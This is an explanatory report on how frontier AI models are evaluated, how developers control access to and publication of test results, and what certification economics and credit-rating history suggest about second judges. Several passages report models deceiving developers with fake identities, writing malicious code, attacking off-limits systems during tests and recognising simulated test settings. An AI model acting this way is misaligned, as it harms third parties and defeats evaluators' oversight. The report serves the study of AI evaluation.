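# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models and the developer's control over how they are judged

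## Who judges a frontier AI model, and what the developer controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release. The developer runs most of these tests itself, decides which outsiders may test the model before release, and writes the main public account of the results. Developer gatekeeping is this control over who may test a model, what evidence they see and what reaches the public. Judgements also come from other sources, ranging from public leaderboards to government institutes. How far these sources reduce the developer's control is an open question, and the answer depends on what exactly the developer controls.

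### What an evaluation is

Testers usually evaluate a model by giving it a set of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes tests of what a system can do, tests for problematic behaviour, and assessments of a company's safety protocols.

A capability test can look like an exam. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored about 56%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The 36 human experts SecureBio recruited averaged 22%.

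Behavioural tests measure what a model does with its abilities. In one of OpenAI's simplest tests, the model gets a task that calls for a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The testers count how often the model's final answer fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed about ten times as often as Astra.

A review of company practices may not involve running the model. Experts might instead read a developer's written safety claims and judge whether it reasoned soundly from its test results to its decision to release the model. This example comes from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build frontier models.

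### One model, from internal testing to system card

OpenAI set the terms for judging Astra more than a year before its release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the three areas of capability it tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two danger levels in each, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI also chooses the tests that show whether a model meets these definitions, and it can revise both the definitions and the tests. In August 2026, when Astra was near the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

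By then, internal testing had itself become a security problem. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's own evaluations suggested that it might be Critical, and on August 7 OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on Astra until it met stricter controls (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

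OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. A company interested only in looking good would be unlikely to volunteer the first verdict, which came with delays to parts of Astra's development and limits on its most advanced hacking functions, available only to a small group of testers. Readers had to take the second verdict largely on trust, because most of the detailed evidence came out two days later, with the model.

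Under the 2025 framework, the release decision passes through three bodies, none of which includes an outside evaluator. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

Outsiders tested Astra before the public could use it. Apollo Research, which looks for strategic deception in models, had three days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, and that 20 or more are often necessary according to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. The security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran tests.

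OpenAI released Astra on September 3 together with its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI included some unfavorable findings in the card. In simulations by the UK institute, Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. But OpenAI also chose where to report this. In the seven-point overview that opens the card, it describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more inclined to act as its makers intend, and omits the simulated attacks, which appear only far into the chapter on alignment.

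OpenAI also revised the text of the card. On September 9 it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a chart it considered confusing. On September 22 it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. To its credit, the company logged these changes at the top of the card.

### Access, publication and release

Developer gatekeeping is made up of separate powers, and an outsider can escape one while remaining subject to the others.

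The developer controls access to the model: who tests it, which version they get, for how long, and how much of its workings they see. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, for two of its three days. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5, to find out whether Astra had become more aware of being tested. By restricting access, a developer can limit what evaluators find without censoring them.

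A developer can control what others learn about its model through its contracts with evaluators and its own announcements. A contract may give the developer the right to stop an evaluator's report (an approval right) or a narrower right to remove specified information from it (a redaction right). *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. The model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it presents false information as fact, was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% around the time the post became widely visible, and 4.2% again later. The score listed for Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, on a difficult mathematics test changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

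OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup, and that it had made fixes so the figures would reflect its best estimates. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic. But the setup can change a score by far more than a few points. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, measured Astra at 63% with its standard harness (the set of tools a model can use during the test) and at 99.9% with a more powerful one. OpenAI reported 99.99% in its post. All of these figures may be accurate, but OpenAI chose which one its readers saw first.

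A reader could correct for this if developers described their tests fully. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any detail on the internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a standard for reporting evaluations, starting with chemical and biological ones. Evaluators who spoke to NPR after Astra's release said the field still had no common rules on what reports should include.

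Of the developer's powers, the release decision is the one outsiders influence least. An evaluator could have complete access and be free to publish, and the developer could still release the model regardless of the findings. Those findings then matter only if someone in the company acts on them, or if ignoring them would hurt the company with customers, investors or regulators.

### Who relies on the developer's word

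Those groups get much of their information from the developer. Buyers use benchmark scores to choose between models, and a high place on a leaderboard can win customers and help recruit engineers, Forlini notes. Investors read the same scores, and OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Regulators also depend on developers' documents. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its safety practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Members of the public are in the worst position to judge a model. Buyers can at least try a model on their own work, but an ordinary user has no practical way to find out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon.

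When a reputation depends on one gatekeeper, a good report is hard to interpret because it may reflect a safe model, lenient tests or selective publication of results. In 2025, for instance, Meta denied that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing a different version from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results had been "fudged". Such doubt also harms a developer whose claims are true, because it cannot easily distinguish itself from one whose claims are false.

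### The parallel channels

Several kinds of outside judge could in principle provide an independent check on frontier models. Public benchmarks need the least cooperation from developers, since their maintainers can test any model that is on sale. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer, mostly work by invitation. Some publish under their own name, as SecureBio did with its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Since the autumn of 2026, a few evaluators have begun working inside the companies. Anthropic has announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Government institutes also test models.

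NPR reports that no law currently mandates third-party evaluation and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it. No such duty is in force yet, but a July 2026 Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Channel | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
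| Public benchmarks and leaderboards | The developer before release; afterwards anyone who can use the product can test it | The benchmark's maintainer for its own results; the developer for the scores it advertises |
| Invited evaluators | The developer | The evaluator, within its agreement with the developer; the developer for the summary in the system card |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, which admits them to its premises and systems | The evaluator, under publication rules agreed with the developer |
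| Government institutes | The developer, where testing before release is voluntary | The institute for its own reports; the developer for the summary in the system card |
| Legally required auditors | The developer, under a legal duty | Depends on the statute |

The developer appears in the access column of every row. Its permission stops mattering only for public benchmarks, and only after the model has been released.

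### Why developers test in-house, and what outsiders add

Developers have serious reasons for keeping most testing in-house, including expertise. Internal teams know their systems well, the Frontier Model Forum argues, and people who combine skill in testing AI with knowledge of biology or computer security are scarce. Astra offers some support for this, because OpenAI's own specialists found more danger in the model than the outside testers at Irregular did. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests. OpenAI's specialists ran the model with up to 64 sub-agents against a browser and an operating system, and obtained working attacks on both. The browser attack took 29 hours, and another 12 to adapt to the official release.

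Speed also matters because developers are often still changing a model's version and settings in the last days before launch, so an outsider who starts early may test something that is never released. Outside testing also raises security concerns, since a tester may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards or may discover flaws that nobody has fixed yet. For this reason, OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. Trade secrets are another concern, so the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary and would protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

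These are reasons to be careful about who gets access and what information they take away, but they do not settle who should judge the results. An internal team that designs both the safeguards and the tests can overlook the same problem in both, and it works for a company with a launch date to meet. Outside evaluators bring other methods and specialist knowledge. They may also depend on the developer for access or money, which weakens the case for using them but does not eliminate it.

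How much an outsider adds depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments by function, and the label "third-party" covers all of them:

- Supplementation lends the developer expertise or staff. OpenAI built one of its biology tests with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, for example. This improves the developer's own judgement but supplies no second one.
- Confirmation checks work that the developer has already done. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they claim to measure, or follow the reasoning from results to conclusions.
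- Robustness assessments apply methods that the assessor chooses, including deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards.

Confirmation can catch errors and overstatement. SecureBio ran its own virology test on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI's figure was 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. The two testers broadly agree, but the score depends noticeably on how refusals are counted.

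An outside evaluator who only checks a developer's tests is limited to what the developer chose to test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models a very hard hacking task with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. Astra never attacked that target, and an outsider who reran the test would presumably have found the same. The UK institute wrote a different test, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra went after out-of-bounds targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, as it was, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. The 60 runs therefore do not establish what Astra would do on a real network, but they do show that OpenAI's result did not extend to a test designed by someone else.

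## What the economics of certification predicts about a second judge

The UK institute's test of Astra found behaviour that OpenAI's own test had missed, and the public learned of it. Neither outcome was guaranteed, because an outside evaluator may test only what the developer has already tested, and a developer may be able to keep an unfavourable verdict secret.

Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets in which a seller knows more about its product than buyers do and chooses what to tell them. The seller may also bring in a certifier, an outside party that examines the product and reports on it. Here the seller is the developer, the product is the model, and the buyers are everyone who has to decide whether to trust it. Predictions about the effect of a second judge vary. Competition between certifiers leads to full disclosure in some economic models and makes the published verdicts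 worse in others. The effect depends largely on who knows that a test took place and who decides whether to publish the result.

### Why silence should count against the seller

Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 10, all grades are equally likely, and a seller can prove its grade at no cost. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so sellers graded 6 or more would do better to prove their grades. That leaves only sellers graded 1 to 5 silent. Buyers who notice this lower their guess to 3, so sellers graded 4 or 5 now gain by proving their grades too. The same reasoning leads the 3s and then the 2s to disclose, until only sellers graded 1 have nothing to gain by it.

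Economists call this unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler, who work on certification, credit it to several papers from 1978 to 1981, including Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them. He may be vague but cannot lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very bad. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything, so full disclosure requires neither a naturally honest salesman nor an auditor.

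These assumptions fit frontier AI badly. If they held, a missing test result would hurt a developer as much as a bad one, and developers would publish nearly everything. But readers cannot easily verify a developer's figures, as the changing hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for Astra showed. Disclosure can also harm security, which is sometimes a good reason to say less, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reason.

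The unravelling argument is weakest when buyers do not know whether there is anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies an audience that is unsure of the facts and also unsure what the speaker knows about them. A silent seller might then have bad news or no news. Buyers who assumed the worst would be wrong about the sellers with no news, so they assume something milder. Unravelling stops because sellers with bad news can stay silent without being treated as the worst.

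Someone reading a system card is in a similar position. The card names the outside evaluators that the developer chose to mention. If another evaluator had tested the model and reached an unwelcome conclusion, the reader might have no way of knowing.

### What a second verdict is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 200 new models are safe, so the probability that a given model is safe is 0.5 before any testing. The developers' own tests pass every safe model and 60% of the unsafe ones. Of the 160 models that pass, 100 are safe, so a developer's pass raises the probability of safety only to 100/160, or 0.625.

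Now an independent evaluator tests the same 160 models. It passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, so 90 safe models and 12 unsafe ones pass. A model with both passes is therefore safe with probability 90/102, or about 0.88. The developer's pass moves the odds that a model is safe from 1:1 to 5:3, and the evaluator's pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

"Independent" here means that, among unsafe models, a mistaken pass by the developer does not make a mistaken pass by the evaluator any more likely. If the evaluator instead reads the developer's results and always agrees with them, it passes the same 160 models, of which 100 are safe. The probability that a passed model is safe stays at 0.625, and the second pass gives the public no new information. This example assumes that the developer's results contain no errors that a rerun would catch. If the evaluator does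 its own work on half the models and copies the developer on the other half, without saying which, the probability rises to about 0.73, which is still lower than with a fully independent evaluator.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the evaluator tests a random half of the 160 models, outsiders don't know which half, and each developer can suppress a failure. Of the 80 models tested, 50 are safe and 30 are unsafe. The evaluator passes 45 of the safe models and 6 of the unsafe ones, and these passes are published. Developers suppress the failures of the other 5 safe models and 24 unsafe ones, so outsiders can't distinguish them from the 80 untested models. Together, the models with no published result include 55 safe and 54 unsafe ones, so each is safe with probability 0.50.

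If every test were publicly registered at the start, a reader could tell models that failed from models that were never tested. A registered test with no published result would mean a failure, so the probability that the model is safe would be 5/29, or about 0.17, while the probability for an untested model would stay at 0.625.

Secrecy therefore raises the probability for a failed model from 0.17 to 0.50, while suspicion lowers it for untested models from 0.625 to 0.50. A developer with no failures to hide has a selfish reason to want a register. The effect also depends on how common outside testing is. If evaluators secretly tested one model in ten, the probability given silence would be 0.61, barely below 0.625, but if they tested nine in ten, it would fall to 0.28. A developer therefore loses very little by hiding a bad report while outside evaluation is rare.

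All of this assumes a reader who thinks about what silence means. Someone who ignores missing reports stays at 0.625 in every case.

### When the certifier chooses what to reveal

The evaluator in the example reports exactly what it finds, but a certifier that earns its income from fees may prefer to reveal less. In Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), sellers know their own quality, and a certifier can investigate it and choose what to tell buyers. For a broad class of cases, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and it can still collect much of the gain from trade.

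With grades from 1 to 10, if the certifier approves every product that reaches grade 1, it approves all of them. Buyers then value an approved product at the average, 5.5, and an unapproved one at 1, because they assume its seller is hiding something terrible. Every seller will therefore pay up to 4.5 for a certificate that contains almost no information. A certifier that published exact grades could not charge that much, because a seller whose product is a 3 would not pay 4.5 to have buyers learn its grade.

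Less extreme versions are common. *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratory, which issues pass-or-fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives exact consumption and expected cost.

Sellers in Lizzeri's model cannot change their quality, but AI developers decide how much to spend on safeguards. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality and finds that a certifier improves it, though not to the level that fully informed buyers would bring about. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that sellers have no reason to invest unless the certifier reveals something, although revealing nothing has the advantage that no one has a reason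 to bribe the certifier. For AI, this suggests that a developer would get little credit for exceeding the minimum if the evaluator reported only a pass.

Lizzeri shows that competition can change the outcome completely, leading certifiers to reveal everything. This is the most hopeful result in the literature for anyone who wants a second judge. The intuition resembles unravelling. When a rival offers the best sellers a more detailed report, the plain certificate covers a weaker group, so the next-best sellers have a reason to switch too.

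### When the seller chooses which verdict to publish

Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will disclose. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) point out that credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, make no such commitment. In their model, an issuer, the company selling an investment, sees an agency's proposed rating first and pays only if it chooses to publish it. The issuer can therefore seek several ratings and publish only the favourable ones, which is known as ratings shopping. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but trusting investors take published ratings at face value.

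Suppose every agency is honest but sometimes mistaken. If there is only one and its rating is bad, the issuer can refuse to buy it but then has no rating to show investors. If there are two and they disagree, the issuer buys only the good rating, and the bad one goes unpublished. Trusting investors see a good rating and buy too much. The issuer may set a price so high that sophisticated investors stay out, so the second agency's information is wasted. The market is better off with one honest agency than with two under the model's assumptions, which include a substantial share of trusting investors.

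That result assumes that all the agencies are honest. Bolton and colleagues also find that two honest agencies beat a single agency that inflates its ratings, and that two agencies work better still if issuers must buy a rating from both. They propose that issuers pay in advance, which removes an agency's reason to inflate its ratings. The issuer could still hide the result, so they add compulsory disclosure of every rating that an issuer commissions. Someone also has to oversee the agency's methods, because an agency that has already been paid may stop trying.

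Skreta and Veldkamp reached a similar conclusion in 2009 without assuming that any agency is dishonest. In their argument, each agency's forecast is unbiased, and the bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice among them. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis. They argue that this happened because assets had become more complex. Honest forecasts of a complex asset differ more, so an issuer gains more by picking the most favorable one.

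If five evaluators score the same model, each with the same amount of normally distributed random error, the average of their scores is unbiased, but the highest score exceeds the true value by about 1.16 standard deviations of that error on average. The excess is 0.56 with two evaluators and 1.54 with ten. Developers therefore gain most from shopping for evaluators when tests are noisy, as tests of AI models are. A developer can even shop without hiring anyone, by submitting several versions of a model to a leaderboard and keeping the best score.

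Shopping similarly makes pass-or-fail verdicts less informative. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing one independent evaluation. If the developer commissions five, and the evaluators' errors are independent, that model has a 67% chance of passing at least one, while a safe model is almost certain to. A reader who knows that the published pass is the best of five should put the probability of safety at about 0.71. A trusting reader who sees only the one pass would still put it at 0.88.

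### What happened when a third credit rating agency arrived

Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's dominated credit ratings for most of the industry's history. A third agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers from 1997 onwards. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport and pipelines.

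In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's market share across industries and years as a natural experiment. They tested whether S&P's and Moody's ratings became better or worse where Fitch's share was larger, after controlling for fixed differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

Ratings became worse by all three of the study's measures. First, when Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, ratings were higher by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. The effect was stronger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Second, ratings reflected the market's view of risk less closely. Their link with the extra interest that investors demanded over government bonds was about a third weaker in industries with a high Fitch share than in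 those with a low one.

The third measure was actual default. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative (below investment grade) were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. These ratios come from a simple specification, and the sample contains fewer than 200 defaults. But even with controls for firms' accounts, industry and year, ratings' power to predict default fell by almost two-thirds.

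Becker and Milbourn think reputation is a more likely explanation for less accurate ratings than ratings shopping. An agency spends money on accuracy now to protect its income later, and accuracy is worth less if a competitor will take part of that income anyway. They doubt ratings shopping is the cause because S&P and Moody's rate essentially every publicly issued US corporate bond, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot avoid their ratings.

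It is hard to be sure that competition caused the decline, because Fitch might, for instance, have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this and found that accounting data predicted defaults no worse where Fitch grew fastest. They also replaced Fitch's actual share with one projected from its 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced. They again found higher ratings under competition, though the size of the effect varied widely.

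Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), however, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used their own controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Their result concerns the level of ratings, so it bears more directly on the claim of inflation than on the default results.

Evidence from other markets is mixed as well. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another competitor, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite earlier work finding that the content of insurers' ratings improved when S&P entered that market, which had relied on one agency.

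Competition between raters can lower quality, but it does not do so reliably. Becker and Milbourn measured how the established agencies changed, but not how well informed investors were overall. An investor who read all three ratings might still have been better informed than one who read only two.

A model by Wang and Xu (2015) offers one reason for the mixed record. In the model, competition makes ratings worse when issuers pay for publication, but reduces rating inflation if agencies can publish ratings that issuers did not request. If a third party pays, all agencies report truthfully. The corporate bond market does not fit this model well, since S&P and Moody's could already publish there without issuers' consent and Becker and Milbourn still found a decline in rating quality. The freedom to publish does not seem to be enough when agencies depend on issuers for most of their income.

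### Where AI models differ from bonds

The first judge in AI is the developer itself. S&P and Moody's were outside firms that sold their judgement, and competition from Fitch could reduce the income that rewarded them for judging well. A developer makes its money from the model, so a new evaluator takes no such income away from it. Becker and Milbourn's explanation would apply more naturally to several evaluators competing for a developer's invitations, because even an evaluator that takes no fee might soften a report to be invited again.

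There is also much less public information about AI models. An agency can rate an ordinary corporate bond from the company's published accounts, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help. This makes AI more like structured products, the bundles of loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Their issuers could avoid a rating by withholding information from the agency. Bolton and colleagues, and Skreta and Veldkamp, had these products in mind when they wrote about ratings shopping.

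Bond ratings are also easier to check, because enough bonds eventually default to compare with the ratings. The feedback is slow, since agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, but millions of users can discover within days that a model invents facts. Reputation may therefore keep developers and evaluators fairly honest about ordinary reliability but do little to keep them honest about rare dangers.

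Credit ratings also have legal force. Many pension funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and an insurer's capital requirements depend on the ratings of what it owns. These rules give issuers a strong reason to want inflated ratings, but they also make downgrades consequential. Few comparable rules depend on an AI evaluator's verdict, so evaluators face less pressure to inflate it, and people have less reason to care about it.

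Finally, an AI model, unlike a bond, may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it spots a test, two evaluators with separate staff and tests could make the same mistake. Their agreement would then count for less than the 0.88 in the example, and neither might realise it.

### Four conditions for a useful second judge

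Given these differences, the theory suggests four things to check in an actual evaluation: whether the evaluator has evidence separate from the developer's, whether outsiders know it was engaged, whether it can publish without the developer's consent, and whether its audience can act on the findings.

The difference between 0.88 and 0.625 comes from separate evidence. A separate organisation provides such evidence only if it designs its own tests, as the UK institute did for Astra, or sees parts of the system that the developer did not select for it.

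Engagements are known if the public learns that an evaluation has begun before anyone knows the result. A register of them would need little more than the evaluator's name, the model and the date. With it, readers would find a missing result informative, and they could give a favorable verdict less weight if it was the best of five. A list that the developer compiles afterwards does not allow this, because the developer can leave out the engagements that went badly.

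Publication without the developer's consent is still a necessary condition when a register exists. In the example, a registered test with no result and a published failure both give 0.17, but only for a reader who checks the register and draws the inference. A trusting reader needs to see the failure itself. Engineers and regulators also need to know what went wrong, which they cannot learn from a missing report. A developer's right to approve publication violates this condition, but a right to redact need not, as long as the verdict remains and readers can see that something has been removed.

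Most of the economic models assume an audience that can act on the verdict, because their buyers always pay less for a product they trust less. In practice, a customer that would deploy an AI model at any probability of safety above 0.1 will do the same thing whether the evaluator passes or fails it. The people a dangerous model might harm are often not its customers. They have no purchase to withhold, so their protection depends on someone else acting on the verdict, such as a regulator, a court or an insurer.

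## What outsiders can test without the developer's permission

Anyone who can buy access to a released model can run it on tasks they choose and publish the results. Such a tester has separate evidence and needs nobody's consent to publish it, which meets two of the four conditions for a useful second judge. But testers can't start until the model is on sale, and they can test it only in the form the developer sells.

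### From a public model to a published score

The tester first needs tasks that the model might fail. Benchmark designers long relied on text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts could answer within several hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this approach obsolete and gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models now score too high to be told apart. Designers can switch to longer tasks or to tasks without a clear right answer, but these cost more to run or leave more room for dispute.

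Testers also try to keep their tasks secret, because a developer could train a model on published answers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, has published only about 15% of its main task set.

METR next puts the model in a scaffold, the harness that supplies its tools, and tries it on a small practice set of tasks. At this stage it chooses a scaffold that suits the model and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This work is called elicitation, and doing it badly will make a capable model look weak. METR then moves to a separate, larger set so that it does not tune the scaffold on the tasks it will score. It runs the model six times on each task, for roughly a thousand runs in all.

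Testing a model on METR's tasks takes about a day in theory, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or the tasks need repair. Scoring adds more work. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them before METR settles the score.

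METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the figure. It does not promise to cover every model, and after an update in May 2026 it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so the lack of a METR estimate is only weak evidence about a model.

Developers cover some of the cost of this testing. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies but also gets free computing credits from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models. A single run of one METR experiment could cost up to $10,000. An outsider without credits could run such an experiment without permission, but would need a large budget.

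### How the set-up changes a score

Scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, depend heavily on how the test is set up. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 74% when it answered each problem once. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. A later model, o4-mini, improved from 92.7% to 99.5% on the 2025 competition when it could run Python code.

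Prompting can reverse a ranking. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in 2023, it reported results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Gemini scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3% when both models reasoned step by step and drew on 32 samples. When the prompt instead contained five example questions, GPT-4 scored higher, at 86.4% to Gemini's 83.7%.

Scores are therefore comparable only if the set-ups match, and often they don't. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces how developers changed theirs from one release to the next. Its author had also written OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks taken from real projects. The post draws on developers' own accounts of how they ran that benchmark:

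| Model | Tasks used | Tools and reasoning | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | – | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool, submit tool | 10 |

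Anthropic put several such scores in one table in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. According to the post, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable.

Averaging 5 runs instead of 25 makes a score noisier but doesn't raise it on average. With 500 tasks, the standard error from run-to-run variation is at most about one percentage point for 5 runs and half a point for 25. Leaving out tasks can have a larger effect. A model that scores 80% on OpenAI's 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Reasoning and tools are probably the most important differences in the table because they change what the model can do, though the post doesn't estimate their effect.

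The post blames hurry more than deceit. If three of ten planned runs fail just before a launch, the company may report the average of five instead of starting again. Custom set-ups can also be reasonable, since developers train models to work with particular tools. The post proposes that an outside auditor run both a standard set-up and the company's own, and publish both scores. Outsiders can already do part of this after release. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis rerun some public benchmarks, but most people cite the developers' numbers.

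### Who produces the rankings

Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks itself and combines the results into one index, so its ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them. It earns money from subscriptions and custom testing for companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, runs its own benchmarks and other people's, and statistically combines scores from many of them. Philanthropy pays for most of its work, although OpenAI funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Vals AI, a startup, tests models on professional work such as legal and financial analysis and keeps many of its questions private.

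Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Each such contest is a "battle". Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

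If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 1, A should win 75% of their battles. Arena publishes these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The method can rank two AI models that have never been compared directly because it links them through shared opponents.

Visitors to Arena can ask anything, so a developer can't simply memorise the answers. But Arena still depends on developers, because it now sells evaluations to the ones it ranks. It began as an academic project at Berkeley and became a company with venture capital in 2025.

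### How developers could shape the Arena ranking

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) scrutinized the Arena leaderboard itself in detail. They combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began asking questions when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. They disclosed their competitor's interest in the outcome.

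Singh and colleagues' best-known finding concerns private testing on Arena, which let some developers enter several unnamed versions of a model, see the scores and publish only one. They collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta, all from just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs.

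A developer can shop for a rating on a single leaderboard by submitting several variants of a model and keeping only the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from doing this but describe its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also tested the practice on the live leaderboard, where two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

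The gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which is about 20 points either way for each score. The experiment thus shows that chance alone was enough to move a model past four rivals. The gap between the different versions is harder to interpret because one may really have been better, and releasing the better version is ordinary product development.

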